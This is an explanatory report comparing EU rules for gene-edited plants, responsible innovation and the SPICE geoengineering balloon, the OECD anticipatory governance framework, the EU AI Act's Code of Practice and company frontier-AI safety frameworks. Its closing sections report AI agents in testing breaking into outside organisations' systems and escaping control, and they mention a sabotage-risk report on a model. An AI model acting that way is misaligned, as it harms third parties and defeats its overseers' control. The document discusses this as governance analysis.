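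| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A check against the criteria | A risk assessment, with data requirements adapted to the plant |
| Decision | A national authority or the Commission declares the plant's status | Consent or authorisation, as for other GMOs |
| Monitoring | None under GMO law | Required unless the company shows that it is unnecessary |
| National bans on growing | Not available under GMO law | Available |
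| Label | "NGT-1" on seeds and other breeding material | GMO label, with the option of listing the altered traits |

The check for category 1 involves no risk assessment. If a company applies before selling a product, EFSA has 30 working days to judge whether the plant meets the criteria, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare its decision. Member states vote, but their vote does not bind the Commission. If the company applies before a field trial, a national authority does the check, and other member states have 20 days to object, but only on the grounds that the plant does not meet the criteria.

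For these plants, EU legislators have made the value judgement once, in advance, rather than leaving it to a vote on each product. This makes sense if equivalence to conventional plants is what matters. However, the criteria mostly count changes to DNA, and a small change can have a large effect. The main safeguard is that a food counts as a "novel food" and needs a separate risk assessment if its nutritional value or level of undesirable substances has changed significantly. People who object to gene editing itself could comment while the EU was preparing the law, including in a 12-week public consultation in 2022, but individual plants have no public comment period.

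The European Union's new regulation requires a free online database of category 1 plants that lists their traits, the techniques used and patent information. EFSA also publishes the applications it receives, but companies can ask it to keep DNA sequences confidential. An outsider may need those sequences to check whether a plant meets the criteria. Companies supply the patent information, and nobody has to verify it.

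The existing rules require a label on most GM food unless the GM content is accidental or unavoidable and makes up no more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. Category 1 food needs no such label. "NGT-1" will appear on a bag of Category 1 wheat seed, but not on the packaging of bread made from the wheat. Organic farmers may not use these plants, so shoppers who want to avoid them can buy organic food, though the organic rules allow accidental or unavoidable traces.

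## Responsible innovation and the OECD's anticipatory governance framework

EU law on GMOs applies once a company wants to test or sell an organism. By then the company has chosen a trait and spent much of its research budget. The public can object to the organism but has had no say in what the scientists tried to make. In the early 2010s, researchers and officials looked for ways to influence a technology earlier, while funders and laboratories were still deciding what to work on.

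Responsible innovation extends responsibility beyond companies and regulators to the funding bodies, universities and scientists who steer research. Companies and regulators manage a product's risks by asking how to make it safe enough. Those who steer research also have to ask what it is for and who wants it. Upstream engagement means discussing research with the public before anyone has settled its applications. In 2011, the European Commission announced that it would reorganise European research policy around responsible innovation, according to *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from the REF, a UK assessment of university research.

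### Four dimensions of responsible innovation

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a widely cited version in the journal *Research Policy* in 2013. They define responsible innovation as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". Fondazione Bassetti's *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), a review of their article, describes its four dimensions:

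- Anticipation: researchers and funders ask "what if?" and compare several possible futures, for instance by writing scenarios. They also avoid exaggerating the benefits.
- Reflexivity: scientists and institutions examine their own assumptions and motives, and do so publicly.
- Inclusion: people outside the laboratory discuss the research. Stilgoe and his co-authors criticise the power that organisers have over such discussions, but still think them worth holding.
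- Responsiveness: researchers and funders change course in the light of what they learn, which may mean changing the purpose of the research as well as the product.

The three academics want institutions to commit to all four dimensions together. A laboratory that writes scenarios and holds public meetings, but will not change its plans, has practised anticipation and inclusion without responsiveness. None of the dimensions produces an estimate of how likely or severe a harm is, so responsible innovation supplements a risk assessment but cannot replace it.

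### The SPICE balloon

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten developed their ideas alongside the British research project Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth because their particles reflect sunlight, and SPICE studied whether people could do the same deliberately. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists the project's goals as evaluating particles other than sulphates, testing a way to deliver particles to the stratosphere, and modelling the effects of spreading them on a larger scale.

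To test the delivery system at one-twentieth scale, the team planned to pump water up a kilometre-long hose hung from a balloon. The project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) that the test would have released 150 litres of pure water, about two bathtubs full, over a deserted field.

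A conventional risk assessment would have found little to worry about. But the project's main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), made the test conditional on a "stage gate". At this checkpoint, an independent panel examined the team's response to five criteria, and advised the research councils whether the test should proceed and on what conditions. The criteria were:

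1. The team has identified and managed the risks, and they are acceptable.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team communicates the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. The team has described possible applications and impacts, and has ways to review them.
5. The team has identified ways to understand the views of the public and stakeholders.

The first two criteria covered ordinary risk management and legal compliance. The other three covered the wider questions of responsible innovation, such as what the hose would eventually be used for. The fifth required ways of finding out what people thought, but did not require their agreement.

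In September 2011 the panel recommended a delay so that the team could consult stakeholders. In *Testbed delay* (2011), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, Watson wrote that the SPICE scientists and engineers supported the delay. He wanted stakeholders to frame the questions and set most of the terms. Environmental groups were cautious because they did not want to undermine their campaigns to reduce carbon dioxide. Watson expected them to talk only if nobody could treat their presence as an endorsement.

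### Why the team cancelled the test

The team called off the test in 2012. Watson gave three reasons:

- No international agreement governed this kind of research. He personally found the test "somewhat premature", but many colleagues disagreed. They pointed out that aircraft capable of injecting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere already existed, so the balloon would not make geoengineering newly possible.
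- Someone had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project was proposed, and the team learned the details only a year into the work. According to SRM360, the applicants were two members of the team.
- Proper consultation would take time. The test results would become less useful as the rest of the project went on, so a further postponement amounted to cancellation.

Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, placed more emphasis on the funder's role in the cancellation. He told the Science Media Centre that EPSRC had not given the go-ahead and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". He considered patents normal in engineering and said that any income would go to a trust fund for causes such as climate charities. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that the team also cited the missing go-ahead in a statement. Nobody had ordered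 the team to cancel. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued, and Hunt's group flew kites to study how wind affects a tether.

Stilgoe and his co-authors concluded that responsible innovation had materially influenced the project. The panel's advice delayed the test, and the delay helped make the test pointless. But the patent and the lack of international rules also mattered, so the case cannot show that the four dimensions alone would have changed the outcome. The three academics were also judging a process they had taken part in. They acknowledged that they had joined after the project was funded, too late to ask whether public money should pay for the research.

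EPSRC could enforce the stage gate because it controlled the money. Hunt explained that the team could not spend it on something EPSRC had told them not to do. A company that paid for its own balloon would not have needed EPSRC's approval, however controversial its purpose.

### The five elements of the OECD framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adapted this thinking for governments. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) calls for a shift from managing technological risks to "getting ahead" of developments. Science ministers endorsed the framework at a meeting in Paris in April 2024, Science|Business reported. China, which is not an OECD member, took part below ministerial level and did not endorse it.

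Headbands that pick up brain signals were among the technologies that worried the ministers. Existing headbands can detect a wearer's mood, and employers might require staff to wear them. The five elements of the OECD framework would apply to headbands roughly as follows.

**Guiding values.** Governments start from broad values, such as human rights, and work out what they mean for a particular technology. For headbands, the right to privacy might become a rule that employers may never see an individual's brain data. The OECD wants people to debate these values and build them into research agendas and designs. It starts from the values "shared by liberal democracies", which makes agreement easier among its members but may make it harder with China.

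**Strategic intelligence** is usable knowledge about where a technology may go and whom it may affect. Officials scan for early signs, diagnose which technologies deserve concern, and study those in depth. For example, they might have noticed an experiment in which University of Texas researchers roughly deciphered people's inner monologue from brain scans. They could then compare a future in which doctors are the main users of this technology with one in which employers are.

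Governments can engage stakeholders by informing them, consulting them, training them to take part, or letting them help design a research strategy, which the OECD calls co-creation. Workers could help decide what headbands should be used for before manufacturers settle the design.

Under **agile regulation**, regulators review their rules regularly and learn from experiments. In a testbed, developers test the technology itself. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator temporarily loosens or changes some rules under supervision to learn how they work. The OECD also recommends rules that specify an outcome, such as keeping brain data secure, when there is little evidence about which technique is best. Voluntary codes and technical standards can complement the law.

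**International cooperation.** Governments share evidence and develop common standards, so that a headband maker gains less by moving to the country with the weakest rules. The OECD concedes that competition between countries pressures them to weaken controls.

### Six factors and IRGC's escalator

To decide how many people to involve, and how deeply, the OECD advises governments to diagnose the technology on six factors. Winickoff (2023), in *Realising the Transformative Potential of Technology*, presented the factors in a draft of the framework:

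- uncertainty;
- risk;
- social licence, or how far the public accepts the technology;
- the pace at which the technology is emerging;
- its strategic importance;
- gaps in governance.

Officials assessing headbands that record workers' brain activity might find that the technology is advancing quickly, that workers dislike being monitored, and that existing rules treat brain data like any other personal data. These findings would be a good reason to begin wide engagement soon. The OECD expects the approach to differ between quantum computing, whose risks and benefits are still speculative, and synthetic biology, where industrial production has begun.

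In IRGC's escalator, the list of participants depends on a single judgement about the type of risk. The OECD's diagnosis covers more factors, including the speed of development and existing rules. However, the framework's policy highlights do not specify who should participate for each result. The factors can also conflict. If a technology is developing fast and the public distrusts it, people need a long discussion but have little time for one. A government that considers a technology strategically important may want either a national debate or secrecy.

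IRGC's rule is therefore easier to check. If an agency calls a risk ambiguous and then invites only experts, critics can show that it did not follow the scheme. An agency that follows the OECD's method could defend a much wider range of choices about whom to include.

The OECD calls for involving experts and society more widely in the in-depth appraisal, which comes after the diagnosis. Officials may therefore decide how widely to consult before they have heard from a wide range of people. IRGC's escalator has the same problem.

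### No verdict, disclosure duty or enforcement

In Winickoff's account of the draft, appraisal informs decisions but does not include making them. The policy highlights of the final framework contain no equivalent of IRGC's three verdicts, and a government could work through all five elements without deciding whether the risk of headbands at work is tolerable.

The highlights also do not list anything that a developer must publish or give to an authority. The draft's values include transparency, which it describes as an honest account of information, its justification and its limits. A headband maker could endorse that value and still keep its accuracy tests secret.

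The framework is guidance, so the OECD cannot penalise a government that ignores it. In his slides, Winickoff recommends "credible sanction mechanisms" for voluntary codes, but whoever runs a code would have to create them. The OECD suggests the framework might inform its future legal instruments.

### The 2025 primer

The OECD has since published more detailed advice on strategic intelligence in *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance* (Robinson and Doherty, 2025), a primer for policymakers. SwissCore's summary of the primer, *Governance of Emerging Technologies*, describes five tools and how useful each is at three stages of policymaking.

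| Tool | What it involves | Defining the need | Designing the policy | Carrying out and reviewing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Looking for early signs of important developments | Highly relevant | Limited use | Relevant |
| Strategic foresight | Comparing alternative futures to find policies that would work in many of them | Highly relevant | Particularly relevant | Relevant |
| Expert-driven technology assessment | Experts study likely developments and effects, with input from stakeholders | Highly relevant | Particularly relevant | Relevant |
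| Participatory technology assessment | Citizens and stakeholders take part in the assessment itself | Highly relevant | Particularly relevant | Especially relevant |
| Text mining | Software looks for patterns in scientific articles and patents | Highly relevant | Limited use | Especially relevant |

Participatory assessment is the only tool rated high at every stage. This supports involving people early, but also suggests that one early meeting is not enough. A panel of workers could help define the problem with headbands, compare possible rules, and later report whether employers were following the rules adopted.

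### Use by governments

The OECD has used the framework several times. Its *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* explains that it organised a toolkit for governing neurotechnology around the five elements and worked with the World Health Organization to develop a tool for assessing new health technologies. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sorts existing AI initiatives, most of them the OECD's own, under the five headings. This shows that the headings can accommodate AI policy, but many of the initiatives began before the framework existed.

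Evidence of use by national governments is weaker. In May 2026 the OECD used the framework to examine its members' synthetic biology policies and found that governments were starting to apply anticipatory principles, but unevenly (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Publishes Policy Paper on Anticipatory Governance for Responsible Innovation*). A policy can match an OECD principle without being inspired by it. The Netherlands and Canada, for example, had already set up horizon scanning for quantum technologies when ministers endorsed the framework. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 horizon scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025, so the practice was common before the OECD recommended it in this form.

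Chile went further on neurotechnology without the framework. It added "neurorights" to its constitution in 2021, and in 2023 its supreme court ordered a company to delete brain data. In 2024 the science minister told the Paris meeting that her ministry was still working out how to turn the constitutional right into enforceable regulation, Science|Business reported. The OECD leaves such detailed rules to governments.

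### Speculation, influence and vested interests

Early engagement requires people to judge something that may never exist. Participants may spend their time on unlikely dangers, or reject useful research because of a distant application. Hunt worried about the harm of holding research back. He expected geoengineering to be cheap enough for some country to try it without international agreement, and wanted careful research first so that others would not have to improvise in a crisis.

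Defenders of anticipation reply that they compare possible futures rather than predict one. Winickoff recommends discussing goals and future products, since people find it hard to relate to a technology that has no definite form yet. This makes the discussion more concrete but does not reduce the uncertainty. The case for early engagement is strongest when a decision is already due, as with the SPICE test, because people then have a specific choice to make.

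Public participation may also have little effect on decisions. After "GM Nation?", the British government based its decisions more on field trials than on the public debate. In SPICE, the team cancelled the test before completing the consultation that the panel wanted. Critics who had not been invited to a formal exercise had meanwhile drawn attention to what the test symbolised, so the public had some influence, but mainly outside the planned consultation.

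Stilgoe and his co-authors accept that public engagement is imperfect, and they include responsiveness in their framework so that institutions must be able to act on what they hear. Winickoff similarly wants organisers to use participants' views in decisions and tell participants how they did so. Both conditions are sensible, but an organiser can meet Winickoff's by explaining why those views changed nothing. A funder could give participants more influence by stating in advance which findings would make it stop or redesign a project.

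Companies and researchers with money at stake have the strongest reason to attend every meeting. The OECD warns that "vocal vested interests" could dominate, yet it also wants governments to involve the private sector early, because companies hold knowledge and will build the products. Winickoff proposes recruiting people from varied backgrounds and overseeing voluntary schemes so that interested parties do not gain undue influence.

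The funder of SPICE could have required every applicant to declare patents and other financial interests before awarding funding. Inviting a varied group of participants would not have revealed the SPICE patent application. Jane Long of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who supported the decision to cancel, called for compulsory transparency and for independent, broadly based boards to oversee geoengineering research.

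## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The OECD leaves writing and enforcing binding rules to governments. The EU adopted such rules for artificial intelligence in 2024, in the AI Act. The Act applies to companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable models must assess the risks, report serious incidents and give a regulator detailed files, but they set their own limits on how much risk is acceptable.

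### Risk classes

The Act divides AI systems into four broad classes according to their use:

- Prohibited: nobody may use AI for certain practices, such as exploiting people's age or disability to manipulate them into harmful behaviour.
- High-risk: companies may sell AI for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices if they manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible.
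- Transparency duties: providers of chatbots, for example, must let users know that they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal risk: spam filters and most other systems have almost no new duties.

In IRGC's terms, legislators have judged whole categories in advance as intolerable, tolerable or acceptable. The brain-scan system from the hospital example would normally be high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body must check. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

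The same general-purpose model can draft a letter, screen job applicants or look for flaws in software, so the Act has separate rules for the model itself. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide such models.

### Which models have systemic risk

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that use them. IRGC and the OECD use the term for the possible breakdown of a whole connected system, such as banking. A model that helped people build biological weapons could pose a systemic risk under the Act even if no such system was close to collapse.

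The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train it. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds it.

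The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

The threshold is easy to check, but it is based on the computation that went into a model rather than on what the model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* expected the systemic-risk duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider capabilities as well as computation, and give companies a quick way to contest their classification.

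### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whether or not they have systemic risk. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers' main duties are to prepare technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy on respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content.

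For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

Developers who release a model under an open licence can avoid some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The copyright policy and training summary are compulsory in either case.

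These articles leave many details unspecified. For example, a company that tests its model for a week and one that tests for six months could both claim to have evaluated their models.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to companies subject to Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

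Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show its compliance with the Act another way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It then applies the framework to each model before release.

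When identifying systemic risks, the company must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down the model. It also looks for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as discrimination, environmental damage and the concentration of power. It may conclude that none of these other risks is a systemic risk of its model. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

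In the analysis step, the company gathers background evidence such as past incidents and forecasts, tests the model, and works out how a capability could lead to harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Either Renn's loss exceedance curve or a one-word rating such as "moderate" would satisfy this requirement.

Outside evaluators should take part in the tests, and a company that involves none must justify this to the AI Office. After release, companies must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

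**Acceptance.** The company compares the results with criteria it set in its framework. It adds a safety margin because tests may miss some of what a model can do and users may find ways around the safeguards. It may proceed only if it judges each identified risk and the overall risk acceptable.

**Mitigation.** If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit access to vetted users. It can also withhold or recall the model.

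The company must also protect the model from theft by insiders and by outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This requirement does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

In a **Model Report**, the company explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can form their own view. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

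An AI developer should submit its Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model is placed on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and submit the rest up to 15 business days later. The developer can launch the model on the day it submits the report, without waiting for a response, whereas a company with a new GM maize needs authorisation before it can sell any seed.

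### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm and runs from when the company knows that its model was directly or indirectly involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of the model itself | 5 days |
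| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company has done in response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days after that.

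Companies have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because a breach can spread within hours, while it may take time to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death. The scheme's weakness is that the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have a later deadline. Signatories therefore also promise to search media reports and incident databases, and to tell users how to report problems.

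### Companies set the acceptance criteria

The Code requires a company to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each risk, based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. The company must justify its tiers, but the Code does not specify a maximum probability of harm.

Under the Code, a company judges a risk either acceptable or unacceptable. It may rely on safeguards when judging a risk acceptable, so "acceptable" includes risks that IRGC would call tolerable.

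Suppose two companies each estimate that their model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills 100 people. The company that set its limit at 1 in 10,000 must add safeguards, while the one that set it at 1 in 500 can proceed. If ten companies each released a model with a 1 in 500 risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 2 per cent. No company has to consider that total, because each judges only its own models.

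The case for leaving the criteria to companies is that they know their models best and that a fixed legal limit would mean little while nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably. The AI Office can also compare the justifications it receives and challenge a weak one. But the company making the judgement also earns the revenue from the release. It has to describe in its framework whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision, and they may have no influence.

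Much therefore depends on whether officials can challenge a company's reasoning. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments.

### OpenAI's framework as an example

OpenAI signed the Code and has published a summary of the framework that the Code requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the company's framework under a Californian law. It covers risks of severe harm, including any material contribution to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its tiers for cyberattacks are an example of acceptance criteria in practice.

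| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help comparable to public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Remove obstacles that keep small organisations from attacking on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |

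OpenAI uses automated tests to see whether a model may have reached a new tier, then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is a sensible safety margin.

However, no tier automatically prevents a release. OpenAI considers the risk that remains after safeguards and withholds the model if that risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". The published document identifies the capabilities that worry the company, but it does not define these levels, specify how likely a disaster would have to be for OpenAI to withhold a model, or list the safeguards that each tier requires.

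OpenAI publishes no risk tiers for harmful manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model. But manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and companies may replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside those four. OpenAI also estimates probability and severity only for the other three, although signatories promise estimates for every risk they identify. The full framework, which only the AI Office can check, may contain more.

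The company "may solicit" input from external experts, which also leaves it some discretion over outside scrutiny. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code, oversees the risks for EU purposes, so the final judgement remains within the corporate group.

### Who receives which information

The Act and the Code together create three levels of disclosure.

| Recipient | What the company provides | What it may withhold |
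|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The full framework, Model Reports and incident reports; more detailed technical documentation on request | Nothing from the framework; from Model Reports, only what national security laws require; from incident reports, what other EU law protects |
| Firms that build on the model | Documentation of its capabilities and limits | Trade secrets and other confidential business information |
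| The public | A summary of the training content; where necessary, summaries of the framework and Model Reports | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

The firms in the middle row need the information to build safe products. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, has to know what the underlying model does badly. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that providers can record the necessary information in one place, on a standard form in the Code's transparency chapter.

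Public disclosure is the weakest part of the arrangement. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", which gives them considerable discretion. They need not publish a summary for a model they can show is about as safe as one already assessed. Companies send incident reports to the authorities, but the Code does not require them to publish these reports.

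EU law on GMOs is much stricter and never lets a company keep its environmental risk assessment secret. Some of the difference is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help an attacker. That reason does not apply to the acceptance criteria, because a company could publish the probability of harm it is willing to accept without making an attack any easier.

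### Who took part in drafting the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part. They commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Working group members and observers had until 30 March to submit written feedback on the last one, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), through a survey.

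Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that AI companies had privileged access, including separate workshops with the experts in charge. The companies had knowledge that the drafters needed, and they would have to carry out the measures. But people who could only answer a survey had less chance to respond to the companies' arguments. It is hard to tell how much this unequal access changed the text, because the Act also limited what the drafters could demand.

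### Continuing advice and the place of affected people

Two permanent bodies advise the Commission. The advisory forum includes industry, small firms, civil society and academics, and advises on the whole Act. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

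People who may be harmed have a much smaller role. Companies can use surveys and community consultations to gather evidence, and can hold regular discussions with affected groups after release, but the Code lists these only as examples, so a company could comply without doing either. No one has to carry out a concern assessment, and the public has no 30-day period to comment on a new model, though it has one for a GM crop.

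Affected people have some ways to complain afterwards. Kennedys, a law firm, points out that signatories to the copyright chapter must name a contact point for complaints. This mainly helps people whose work appears in the training data. The AI Office has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for firms that build on a model. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had asked for a whistleblower channel because employees may be the first to notice that a company is ignoring its own framework.

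### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

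The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. When the Code was published in 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Arab48 reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A request does not mean that the Office has found a breach of the law.

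Over the summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. In October the Commission confirmed that it had asked both companies for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission was asking because, although the companies had reported incidents, it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that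 companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, a reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident offers limited protection.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not apply to a model still being tested. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

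The Commission's reading has a practical advantage, since otherwise a developer could cause serious damage with an unreleased model without breaching the Act. But an exemption for testing would normally cover tests that go wrong, so a court might disagree. Signatories have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, which makes it awkward for them to rely on the exemption, although a voluntary promise cannot extend the law.

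The Commission has not yet announced a fine or a formal finding against Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings by January 2027. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies.

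## Company safety frameworks for advanced AI

Some AI developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework the same year. The EU's Code of Practice now requires signatories to share their frameworks with the AI Office, and a California law requires large developers to publish theirs. Companies still decide most of what the frameworks contain.

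### From a named risk to a required safeguard

The frameworks differ in detail, but most follow the same four steps:

1. Name a severe risk. Most companies cover two to four areas, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. Set a capability threshold. The company describes what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to become serious. One of Meta's examples is a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help.
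3. Test for it. Evaluators try to get the most out of the model, since attackers would do the same. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.
4. Require safeguards before going on. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. In principle the company should not go on until it can provide this, but most frameworks contain no clear, binding commitment to halt development if it cannot.

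In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards against misuse. It would vet customers who needed looser restrictions, use software to check requests and answers in real time, follow up with slower and more thorough checks, and have staff respond quickly whenever someone found a way around the other three.

Companies use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk because they can test whether a model finds flaws in software, for example, but cannot directly measure the chance of a disastrous attack next year. Even the test results may be unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

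### The Seoul commitments

Before the international summit in Seoul in May 2024, only a few companies had safety frameworks for advanced AI; the summit made them a general expectation. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which covered accountable governance, public transparency and risk mitigation, according to NCC Group's *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024). Signatories also agreed to explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks, though a company could meet this commitment by stating that they play none.

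The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. That month was the deadline for the original signatories to publish their frameworks. Twelve companies eventually did so, but others, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had not published one when researchers compared the frameworks.

Some doubted voluntary promises from the start. At a summit before the one in Seoul, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany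 them.

Governments also made a commitment in Seoul, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Such thresholds would have taken part of the decision about which risks are tolerable away from the companies.

### Turning a risk tolerance into thresholds

A capability threshold does not show how much risk a company accepts. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed that developers first set an acceptable level of risk and then derive their thresholds from it. Most of the group worked at SaferAI, which also rates AI companies' risk management, and their proposal borrowed heavily from practices in aviation and nuclear power.

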